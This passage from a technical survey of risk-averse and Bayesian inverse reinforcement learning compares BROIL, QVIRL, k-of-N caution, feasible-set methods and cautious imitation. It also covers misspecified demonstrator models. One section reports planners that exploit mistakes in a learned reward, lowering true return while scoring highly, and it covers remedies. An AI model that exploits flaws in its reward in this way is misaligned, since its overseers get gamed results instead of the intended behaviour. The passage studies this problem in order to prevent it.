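In the main test with demonstrations, a simulated robot has to pick up pieces of rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. One of the researchers steered the robot by hand to produce three pairs of demonstrations and marked the better one in each pair. The pairs were meant to show that collecting rubbish is good, that entering the grey area is bad, and that doing well on both is best. The reward has separate weights for being in the grey area, being in the white area and picking up a piece of rubbish.

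Three comparisons leave these weights very uncertain. The posterior came from Bayesian REX, and PG-BROIL used it in training with α = 0.95. The table shows averages over 10 training runs, each tested in 100 episodes of 100 steps. Preference-based RL fits the single most likely reward to the comparisons, and RAIL is a version of GAIL that guards against unlucky episodes.

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in the grey area |
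|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Preference-based RL | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian REX (mean reward) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL (λ = 0.8) | 8.4 | 0.1 |

Bayesian REX and PG-BROIL used the same kind of posterior, so the large gap between their results comes from how they used it. The mean reward correctly penalised the grey area, but it gave about equal weight to being in the white area and to picking up rubbish. The better demonstrations usually spent more time in the white area, and three comparisons weren't enough to show that this was a side effect. With equal weights, an agent that stays in the white area for 100 steps earns 100 units, and collecting 8.4 pieces of rubbish adds only 8.4 more.

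Many of the sampled rewards, however, gave the white area a negative weight. Under those rewards, idling there loses reward at every step, and only picking up rubbish offsets the loss. PG-BROIL had to do reasonably well under these rewards too, so it learned to collect rubbish.

This is a different benefit from avoiding a rare disaster. Rubbish appears only in the white area, so the agent can collect it for extra reward without visiting the grey area. A perfect planner would therefore have collected it under the mean reward as well. The agent trained on the mean reward probably failed to do so because the signal for rubbish was so weak compared with the steady reward for staying put. The result shows that hedging can give a learning agent a more useful signal, but it is weaker evidence that the mean was the wrong objective.

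### A shifted robot arm and a boxing game

In a second test by Javed and colleagues, the arm learned from five comparisons in which the uncertain region was never near the goal and no demonstration entered it. The arm was then trained and tested with goals in random places, sometimes with the region in the way. Under the posterior, reaching the goal was certain to be good, but the weight on the region ranged from −1 to 1, and its mean happened to be positive.

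| Method | Steps in the uncertain region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Preference-based RL | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX (mean reward) | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL (λ = 0.15) | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Episodes lasted 200 steps. PG-BROIL avoided the region without spending less time at the target, so hedging had almost no downside here. Fewer steps in the region counted as better in this comparison, but the demonstrations didn't show whether the region was good or bad. In the earlier test with the same arm, the region gave a bonus 80% of the time. If that had been true here, Bayesian REX would have been right to enter. The experiment shows that PG-BROIL is cautious when the demonstrations leave the reward uncertain, but it doesn't show that caution earned more reward.

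The third test, the Atari game *Boxing*, has a true score, which is the hits the agent lands minus the hits it takes. The agent saw three comparisons of mediocre play. Its reward had weights for landing a hit, taking a hit and keeping away from the opponent. The mean reward and the most likely reward both favoured landing hits and did not account for the danger of standing close to the opponent. PG-BROIL optimised for several rewards at once, so it also learned to avoid being hit. It scored 23.9 on average, while the other five methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. This is better evidence for hedging than the arm test because the result is measured by a score that the agents never saw.

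### How far these results can be trusted

Javed and colleagues report PG-BROIL's results on TrashBot and Boxing at the value of λ that worked best. Bayesian REX with the mean reward is in effect the same method with λ fixed at 1, so the comparison is between the best of several PG-BROIL settings and a single setting of Bayesian REX. The gaps in both tasks are probably too large to be explained by this difference. But someone with a real robot has no true score for choosing λ, and there is no obvious default, since the reported values were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.15 in the three tasks.

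The arm and Boxing results each come from only three training runs. In Boxing, PG-BROIL's score had a standard deviation of 13.5, so its average could change noticeably with more runs.

Behavioural cloning, GAIL and RAIL received only the better demonstration from each pair. These methods copy the demonstrations they receive, so including the bad ones would have been worse, but excluding them left the methods with half the data and no information about what to avoid. The comparison with Bayesian REX is fairer because both methods used all the preferences.

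GAIL might also have needed more training. With 82 times as many training steps in TrashBot, it still collected only 3.3 pieces of rubbish, although its time in the grey area fell to 0.35 steps. In the same comparison, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey area, compared with 0.1 in the main results. PG-BROIL's advantage in collecting rubbish therefore looks more reliable than its advantage in avoiding the grey area.

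Another weakness is that Javed and colleagues reduced the posterior sample to 20 rewards. In TrashBot, where α = 0.95, the worst 5% of these equally weighted samples was a single reward, so the CVaR was the return under that reward. In the other two tasks, where α = 0.9, the tail contained two rewards. A different set of 20 samples could have led to a different policy.

### Hedging with an accurate posterior

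In their 2026 paper on QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the value of hedging from the quality of the posterior. On the 100 random grids where they had compared the posteriors from ValueWalk, QVIRL and AVRIL, they computed two policies from each posterior. One maximised the mean return and the other maximised the average over the worst 10% of cases. In BROIL's terms, these are λ = 1 and λ = 0 at α = 0.9.

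They then scored every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's nearly exact posterior. Returns are scaled as before, with a random policy at 0 and the best policy under the true reward at 100, but averages over the posterior can exceed 100.

| Posterior used for planning | Objective | True return | Mean over the reference posterior | Worst 10% of the reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
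| ValueWalk | mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| None (best policy for the true reward) | – | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With the nearly exact posterior, hedging raised the return in the worst 10% of cases by 2.2, less than the standard error of either policy's figure. Some gain was expected, because the hedged policy was chosen to maximise this return, but it was small. Hedging also reduced the mean return by 4.4, twice as much, so a user choosing between the two policies with BROIL's objective would hedge only if λ were below about a third. The return under the true reward hardly changed.

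With QVIRL's posterior, hedging reduced the mean by 16.8 but improved the bad cases by only 0.7. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL approximates the tail less accurately than the mean. An agent that optimises CVaR relies on the tail, which is the hardest part of the posterior to get right, and here it guarded against the wrong cases.

With AVRIL, by contrast, whose posterior is poor, hedging improved every score. Bajgar and colleagues write that CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods, but AVRIL's mean rose from 5.4 to 27.1. They don't explain the improvement. AVRIL may at least be more uncertain about states the demonstrator didn't visit, which would keep a cautious agent nearer to the ones she did. Even so, the hedged AVRIL policy achieved only about half the true return of QVIRL's unhedged policy, so a better posterior improved the return much more than hedging did.

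The last row shows why these scores can mislead when used to judge safety. The policy that was best under the true reward scored very badly in the worst 10% of cases. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the best policy passed through others that could be bad under the posterior. A good CVaR means that an agent is safe given the information it has, and choosing policies this way can rule out the best behaviour.

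### When hedging pays

Hedging can improve the bad cases only if the policy with the best mean is exposed to them, and in the random grids it mostly wasn't. Each cell's reward had an independent normal prior with a mean of −1. An unknown cell was therefore slightly unattractive on average, which gave an agent that maximised the mean a reason to prefer cells it knew to be good. Because the rewards were independent, high and low values would also partly cancel out along a long path over unknown cells.

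The tasks in which PG-BROIL did well are different in both respects. The unknown ground is attractive on average but has a 5% chance of a very large loss, and a single unknown number sets the reward for all of it, so if one step across it is bad, every step is. In TrashBot and Boxing, too, a few weights determine the reward everywhere, so an error in one of them affects the whole episode.

Whether hedging is worthwhile also depends on how much performance the safer option sacrifices. The arm could go around the uncertain region and still reach its target, but in the grids the cautious policy lost twice as much mean return as it gained in the tail.

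Hedging may also help when the mean reward is misleading, as in TrashBot and with AVRIL. In these cases it compensates for a fault in the inference or the training, and the user could often do better by repairing that fault, for example by adding a comparison in which the robot sits idle in the white area. The evidence supports checking first whether the two objectives lead to different policies, and how much worse each policy scores on the other objective. It doesn't show that hedging is generally better than planning with the mean reward.

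### Learning caution from disagreement

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a related method called k-of-N. The agent draws N reward functions from its posterior, evaluates its current policy under each, keeps the k under which the policy does worst, and improves the policy against those. It then draws N new reward functions and repeats.

The ratio k/N corresponds to 1 − α. With k = N, the agent maximises the mean, and with k = 1 and a large N, it approaches the worst case. As N grows with the ratio fixed, the objective approaches CVaR. For small N, it is only a rough approximation. With 1-of-10, for example, the worst of ten draws comes from the worst 10% of the posterior only 65% of the time, whereas CVaR at 0.9 averages over only that 10%.

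The agent in these experiments learns from true rewards in familiar situations, not from demonstrations, and must then act in new situations where it sees no rewards. The researchers used 2,000 neural networks in place of an exact posterior, training each on the same rewards from a different random start. Their predictions agree where they have data and tend to differ elsewhere.

In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. It can also ask for help, which always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent is shown pictures of clothing. An agent using a single network asked for help on less than 2% of them. An agent using 1-of-20 asked on 89% of them and on 68% of pictures of letters, but on only 2% of ordinary digits. Nobody had told the agent that asking for help was safe. All the networks had learned that asking always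 earned the same small reward, so it was the only action for which their predictions agreed.

These high figures apply when the agent considers one picture at a time. When it chose a single policy for all the clothing pictures together, 1-of-20 asked for help on only 29%. A network that predicts a low reward for a guess on one picture may predict a high reward for a guess on another, so most of the risk doesn't show up in an average over 10,000 pictures. BROIL also averages over starting states before it looks for bad hypotheses, so it can accept a large risk in one state if the other states make up for it.

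Caution also depended on having enough data. When the networks had trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, a smaller k no longer made the agent ask for help more often. The networks hadn't learned that help was reliable, so their predictions for the safe option differed too. With 10% of the digits, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set.

In another task, agents drove on a grid. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road during training, but also on the road in the test. Agents that maximised the mean almost always drove at full speed, because they had learned that driving fast on the road earns reward. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and k-of-N gave those networks more influence. If none had generalised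 this way, no choice of k would have made the agents cautious.

The method needed a table of all states and known transitions between them, and it had to evaluate the policy exactly in every round. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, applied the idea to a task with more than 10¹⁸ states. A robot waters plants in a room but observes its rewards in only one half of the room. With a single reward network, it correctly watered familiar plants in the other half. It also watered cacti there at a similar rate, although it lost a point each time, because it had never seen that penalty.

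The researchers then placed cacti in the observed half and unfamiliar plants in the other, and trained 500 reward networks. The table shows how often the robot watered each kind of plant per episode with a single network, and how this changed under two cautious settings. All figures are averages over 30 runs.

| Plant | Single network | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, observed half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
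| Familiar, unobserved half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| Unfamiliar, type A | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| Unfamiliar, type B | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| Unfamiliar, type C | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

The cautious robots watered type A about a fifth as often without neglecting the familiar plants, and the milder setting gave almost all of the benefit. Nearly all of the difference came from type A, since the robot hardly ever watered the other unfamiliar plants anyway. The type A figure of 4.01 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. As with the robot arm, nothing established that watering the unfamiliar plants was wrong.

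### Other tests of cautious planning

A simpler planner gives each state the worst reward that any sample assigns to it. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) tested this method and one that uses the mean reward minus a multiple of its variance, on grids of 144 cells. Ordinary planning software can handle both because each produces a single reward function.

However, treating each state separately makes the agent more pessimistic than maxmin. Suppose a path crosses two cells, one with a reward of −10 and the other with a reward of 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The path's total reward is −10 under either hypothesis, but this planner counts it as −20. Liampas found that both versions made the planned paths less uncertain, but named "blindness to success" as a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the same problem when they expected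 a cautious robot to avoid a pot of gold.

In a larger recent test, *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied robots that plan with a reward learned from human preferences. The planner starts from a policy copied from data and generates 256 random variations of the policy's next 20 actions. It scores these plans with the learned reward and combines them, giving more weight to higher scores. A harder search concentrates the weight on the few best-scoring plans.

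With a reward learned from crowd workers' comparisons, searching harder reduced a simulated running robot's true return from 480 to 262. With the true reward, it raised the return from 884 to 980. In another task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, using a reward learned from 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, who agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where they stated a preference. With hard search, the arm failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, while the copied policy opened it every time. The planner had found plans that the learned reward rated too highly, and accuracy on the original comparisons did not reveal this.

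Bakshi and Bose's remedy is a form of worst-case planning that compares the planner with its own starting point, much as baseline regret compares an agent with the demonstrator. They proved that

guaranteed gain = predicted gain − error spread × distance moved,

where the error spread measures how much the learned reward's mistakes vary across the 256 plans, and the distance measures how far the planner's weights depart from equal weights. Choosing the single best plan of 256 is a distance of about 16, so its predicted gain must be more than 16 times the error spread before any gain is certain. Their rule searches only as hard as this guarantee justifies. If the errors vary as much as the scores themselves, it doesn't search at all.

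They estimated the error spread from 100 ranked pairs of plans, using the simulator's true returns where a real user would need a person's judgement. The rule was the safest of the remedies they tested. It kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return on the drawer task and a similar one, so running the copied policy unchanged would have done better there. In tasks where searching did help, the rule was too cautious to gain much. Averaging over several learned rewards helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Asking people to label the paths that the planner produced helped most, because those are the paths on which it exploits the reward's mistakes.

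## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Bayesian IRL assumes that the demonstrator's mistakes are random and that she makes large ones less often than small ones. But people also make the same mistake over and over. They keep to an old route after a better one opens, or put off unpleasant work. If the learner treats such a habit as a preference, its posterior can concentrate on the wrong reward. BROIL can't correct this, because it hedges only among rewards that are still plausible under the posterior.

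### How a habit becomes evidence

At the fork in the earlier example, the Q-value of turning left is 0.1 higher than that of turning right under reward A and 0.1 lower under reward B. If β = 10, each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of A by e. Suppose the two rewards are equally probable at first and B is true, but the demonstrator goes left 80% of the time because she learned the route when roadworks blocked the right-hand path.

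The table shows what a learner concludes if exactly 80% of the choices are left turns. Going right is worth 0, and going left is worth 0.1 under A and −0.1 under B.

| Choices seen | Probability of B | Most weight CVaR can give B at α = 0.95 | CVaR of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7% | 95% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 4.9% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 0.012% | 0.10 |

After five choices, an agent with λ = 0 goes right, which is correct. After ten, it goes left, so the extra demonstrations have made its decision worse. After 20 choices, a set of 2,000 independent posterior samples has a 99% chance of not including B.

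A lower β only delays the error. With β = 1, the learner needs 100 choices to become as confident as it would be after ten choices with β = 10. Estimating β from the data doesn't help either, because under B the probability of a left turn is at most one half for any positive β.

The most harmful habits produce the strongest false evidence. If the better path under each reward is ahead by 1 instead of 0.1, each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 22,000. The Boltzmann model gives almost no probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward. It therefore quickly rules out the rewards under which the habit does the most damage, and those are the rewards a cautious agent needs to consider.

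A robot that only repeats the demonstrator's route does no worse than she does. The danger comes when it applies the inferred reward, including the false preference, somewhere else.

### The value of β in BROIL's experiment

BROIL's grid experiment shows that β can affect the policy. At λ = 0, the version that maximises absolute return departed from the demonstration in one state. A NeurIPS reviewer guessed that the planner was indifferent between two actions, but Brown and colleagues attribute the departure to their relatively small β of 10. With that β, the posterior included rewards under which the demonstrator had made an occasional mistake. With a large β, the robust policy matches every demonstrated action.

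Whether the agent copied that step therefore depended on an assumption that a single demonstration couldn't test. The effect was probably small here, since Brown and colleagues found very similar results across a range of values for β.

Another reviewer called misspecification of the prior "the key issue", and a third asked for theory or experiments on how BROIL performs when the reward distribution is wrong. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, using statistical techniques that limit the damage from a bad prior or using a posterior from a more robust form of Bayesian IRL.

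### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we cannot correct the model of the demonstrator by learning her biases along with her reward from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The pair explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

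Every reward can be paired with a planner that produces the person's policy π, because the planner could be "follow π whatever the reward is". Someone who always goes left at the fork may want to go left and plan well, or want to go right and plan badly. More demonstrations can't show which is true, since the result holds even when the learner knows the person's whole policy. Watching the person in other environments may not help either, although it can narrow down an optimal demonstrator's reward.

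If every reward remains possible, hedging offers little protection. For any policy the agent chooses, there is a reward under which it loses at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two actions, each worth either 1 or −1. If their values differ, choosing the worse action loses 2 compared with choosing the better one, and tossing a coin still loses 1 on average.

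Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. They argue that three useless explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner always produces π.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each state, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
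- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before acting, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the useless ones. A realistic account would have to include the strength of each bias in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as irrational. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the results assume a "reasonable" language. The argument about opposite rewards is the most secure because it needs only a language that can express a change of sign briefly.

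IRL can still be useful despite this result, but the learner needs an assumption about how people plan that doesn't come from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and suggest that people can judge each other's wishes because they share such assumptions. The Boltzmann model is one example, and it rules out the reversed explanation. Other researchers have modelled specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred the bias and the reward together. This can correct for a habit only if the model includes the right kind of bias.

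### Which errors are harmless

The Boltzmann model doesn't have to be exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which differences between the real demonstrator and the assumed one affect the result. They consider a learner that has unlimited data and finds a reward under which its model reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour.

A learner that uses the Boltzmann model infers a reward with the correct optimal policies if the demonstrator's most frequent actions in each state are the optimal ones. How she distributes her mistakes among the other actions doesn't matter. If right is better at the fork, the learner infers the correct preference when the demonstrator goes right 51% of the time, but the wrong one when she goes right 49% of the time.

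A BROIL agent needs to know the optimal policy for each reward and how much worse the other policies are. Skalse and Abate show that ranking all the policies correctly is much harder than identifying the optimal one. The Boltzmann model guarantees a correct ranking only if its sole error is the value of β. The maximum entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus, and a model that assumes an optimal demonstrator tolerates no errors.

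Even an error in β alone can affect BROIL, because it changes the inferred scale of the reward.

A wrong discount factor can be more harmful. Suppose a demonstrator can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later. If her discount factor is 0.5, the later reward is worth only 0.75 to her, so she takes the first. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 infers that the later reward is at most 1.11. Now suppose the robot can get either reward immediately, but taking the second carries a penalty of 0.2. It should take the second, for a net value of 1.3, but it takes the first because the learner's upper bound on that net value is 0.91.

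Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. They find this surprising because researchers usually choose the factor somewhat arbitrarily. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that the result should apply to most models of behaviour. There are exceptions, such as tasks where only one transition carries a reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best.

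These results treat any change in the optimal policies or their ranking as a failure, however small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the size of the error. The measure removes differences due to shaping, rescales both rewards to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 for two rewards that rank all policies identically and 1 for a reward and its negative. A model is ε-robust to a certain kind of demonstrator if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one.

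They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often real demonstrators cause such errors. They also see reason for concern in practice, because human demonstrations differ detectably from data that the standard models generate, and earlier research found that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic. For example, if a demonstrator walks past a side door because she hasn't noticed it, her behaviour gives no information about the room behind it.

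### Ignoring a few bad actions

A learner can detect some errors in demonstrations because they are rare. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) uses the example of taxi drivers. Most know the roads and take efficient routes, but a few are new to the job or take detours to raise the fare.

Their method gives each demonstrated action its own reliability c, between 0 and 1, which takes the place of β:

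P(a|s) ∝ exp(c × Q\*(s,a)).

At c = 1, the learner treats the action as informative evidence. Near c = 0, all actions are about equally probable under every reward, so the action provides almost no evidence. Zheng and colleagues write c = exp(−g²) and give g a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak at zero strongly favours values of c close to 1 and whose long tails still allow a few close to 0.

The algorithm alternates between estimating the reliability c of each action under the current reward and updating the reward, giving less weight to unreliable actions. Suppose a driver has two options and picks the one whose Q-value is lower by 5 under the current reward. This choice has a probability of 0.7% if c is 1 but about 50% if c is near 0. The algorithm therefore lowers c for that action, so the action has little influence on the next estimate of the reward.

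Zheng and colleagues report that the method learned rewards from simulated data and real vehicle routes more accurately than earlier methods did, and that it identified unreliable behaviour.

The method depends on bad actions being rare. At the fork, where the habit accounts for 80% of the choices, the method would still favour reward A and might treat the correct right turns as noise. It also can't supply BROIL with a posterior directly, because the published algorithm estimates a single reward. Someone would first have to sample rewards using the same likelihood.

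### Declaring how bad each demonstrator may be

Kim and colleagues replace the likelihood with a limit on how much return each demonstrator loses. They don't assume anything about why she loses it, so the limit covers a habit as well as a random mistake. Let d_k be demonstrator k's occupancy measure, rescaled to sum to 1, and let ε_k be the declared limit. A reward r belongs to the feasible set if, for every demonstrator k,

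max over d of rᵀd − rᵀd_k ≤ ε_k,

where d ranges over all achievable occupancy measures. To fix the scale, the entries of r can't be negative and must sum to 1. All these conditions are linear, so a linear programme can search the set.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if

ε′ < (share of the new demonstrator's occupancy in unvisited state-action pairs) / (number of pairs already visited).

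For example, suppose earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs, and a new one has 20% of her occupancy elsewhere. A reward of 1/50 on each old pair and 0 elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, but the new one loses 0.2/50 = 0.004. Declaring a limit below 0.004 for her therefore removes this reward from the set. Such a limit is sufficient to shrink the set but not necessary, because the set shrinks exactly when the new limit is below the largest loss she has under any reward still in it.

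The method can work without a near-optimal demonstrator. If each demonstrator knows a different part of the task, together their constraints can rule out the rewards under which the truly optimal policy does badly. The proof requires some of the declared limits to be nearly exact, because a loose limit rules out little.

### Can good evidence be outvoted?

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum entropy and ranking methods can keep a large error even when the feasible set has almost none. In their first example, one of two actions is better. One demonstrator picks the better action 99% of the time and has a declared limit of 0.01. Several others always pick the worse action and have a limit of 1, which rules out nothing. In the feasible set, the worse action can be ahead by at most about 0.01.

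A maximum entropy learner adds up the evidence from all the demonstrators instead. If it uses β = 1 for everyone, three bad demonstrators are enough to make it assign the entire reward to the worse action. Trusting the bad demonstrators less helps, but with β = 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the others, about 100 bad ones would still reverse the preference.

The example for ranking methods has three actions. The best demonstrator always takes action 1, two mediocre ones nearly always take action 2, and the worst always takes action 3. The learner is given three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the better demonstrators above the worst, and assigns the entire reward to action 2. However, none of these comparisons ranks the best demonstrator above the mediocre ones, whereas the feasible-set method was given a declared limit of 0 for the best demonstrator, which means she is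 optimal. Part of the difference between the two methods' results therefore comes from the feasible-set method having better information.

### Tests on portals and arithmetic

The first experiment used a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals that could move the agent to another cell. In one set of tests, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to 20. In the other set, each demonstrator knew a different single portal. The demonstrators otherwise took the best route without portals. The learner saw 100 paths of 40 steps from each demonstrator, with a declared limit of 0.1 for all of them.

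The table shows how much return the truly optimal policy would lose under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

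The second row is the more impressive result, because none of those demonstrators was close to optimal. The maximum entropy method hardly improved, because the demonstrators mostly ignored any given portal.

A weakness of the measure is that a constant reward, which always remains in the set, would get a perfect score of 0 while giving a planner no guidance. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing the reward in the set under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a deliberately poor policy. A test of policies trained on the learned rewards would be more convincing.

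The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer was a sequence of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training on 2,000 problems, the model was given 200 new ones and compared their correct answers with answers that had one wrong tool name.

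With the feasible-set method, the model preferred the correct answer 63.7% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75.2% after learning from all five. With maximum entropy, the average was 32.3%, worse than guessing. These figures are averages over ten runs.

The comparison again favours the feasible-set method. Its poor reference policy wrote "unknown" for every tool, which gave it direct evidence that "unknown" was bad. The maximum entropy learner was trained only on data from the demonstrators, who wrote "unknown" for four of the five tools. The test also measured only how well the model ranked pairs of answers, and nobody trained a model to solve problems with the learned reward.

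### If the declared limit is too tight

All the guarantees assume that no demonstrator loses more than her declared limit under the true reward. If one does, her constraint removes the true reward from the set. Later demonstrators can't restore it, because each new constraint can only remove rewards. A maxmin planner can't guard against doing badly under the true reward, because it considers only the rewards left in the set.

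Suppose the true reward in the fork example is 1 for going right and 0 for going left. A demonstrator who goes left 80% of the time then loses 0.8 on average. If we set the limit on this loss to 0.1, the feasible set contains only rewards that make left worth up to 0.5 more than right, or right worth up to 0.125 more than left. This excludes the true reward, which makes right worth 1 more. The correct limit of 0.8 keeps the true reward but also keeps every other reward, so the demonstrations provide no information.

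Contradictory constraints can leave the set empty, which shows that something is wrong. In this example, however, the set contains many rewards, so it does not show the problem.

Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits when the correct ones are unknown, then tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. This requires a measure of performance that doesn't rely on the learned reward, because without one the user has to guess ε instead of β.

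### Imitating without inferring a reward

An agent can avoid the question of why the demonstrator acts as she does by predicting only what she would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses are models of the demonstrator's behaviour instead of rewards. At each step, it does the following:

1. Rank the models by posterior probability.
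2. Keep each model whose probability is at least a small fraction of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
4. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose the action, and update the posterior with her choice.

Suppose the kept models assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 to the demonstrator going left at the fork. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.3. If further evidence eliminates the 0.5 model, the imitator goes left with probability 0.7 and asks with probability 0.1. If the models disagree completely, it always asks.

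As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove two main results. The first puts an upper limit on how likely an event can be with the imitator if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control the whole time. The second is that the probability of asking falls towards zero over time. An imitator that always asked would be safe too, so the first result is useful only together with the second.

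The proof makes almost no assumptions about the environment. It doesn't require the environment to restart, which matters for a robot that can't undo a crash. It does require the demonstrator's behaviour to match one of a countable list of models, and the imitator must give that model a prior probability above zero. The list can be very broad, such as every computer program that runs in linear time. The fraction in step 2 should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than the true model's prior probability, which the designer has to estimate.

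Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a "yes" to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match these probabilities.

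Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, which is about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests expected in that time. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The true model was on the list, so the example doesn't test what happens when it is missing.

This approach needs no theory of the demonstrator's mistakes, but it can't correct them. At the fork, the imitator would eventually go left 80% of the time, just as she does. Its guarantee is therefore useful only if her behaviour is safe enough. It also needs her to be available whenever the models disagree, which will happen most often in unfamiliar situations. A robot with nobody to ask in such a situation would need another way to decide.

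## Robustness to chance and to a changed environment

Many papers on "robust" or "risk-averse" imitation learning address risks other than an uncertain reward. BROIL guards against uncertainty about which reward hypothesis is true. Other methods guard against chance events during a single run, such as a wheel slipping, or against changes in the transition probabilities, which may occur when a robot moves from the simulator to the real world. Researchers call risk from chance events aleatoric, and risk from not knowing the true reward or dynamics epistemic. A policy that is safe against one of these risks can still perform badly under another.

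### Two routes with opposite risks

Suppose a robot can reach its charger over an icy bridge or across a lawn. It has a 10% chance of falling on the bridge, and a fall gives a return of −100 under every reward hypothesis. The lawn is never slippery, but there is a 10% probability that its owner hates tracks on the grass, in which case crossing it also gives a return of −100. Otherwise, both routes have a return of 0. The table uses α = 0.9.

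| Route | Mean | CVaR over single runs | CVaR over reward hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy bridge | −10 | −100 | −10 |
| Lawn | −10 | −10 | −100 |

The column for single runs uses the mean reward, under which every trip across the lawn returns −10. An agent that measures risk this way takes the lawn. BROIL averages over falls before it compares hypotheses, so it takes the bridge for every λ below 1.

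Pooling both kinds of risk into one distribution would give each route a CVaR of −100, even though the risks differ in practice. Over 1,000 trips, the bridge causes about 100 falls, while crossing the lawn is either fine every time or wrong every time. Asking the owner would resolve the uncertainty about the lawn but would not reduce the risk of falling on the bridge.

### Matching the demonstrator's attitude to chance

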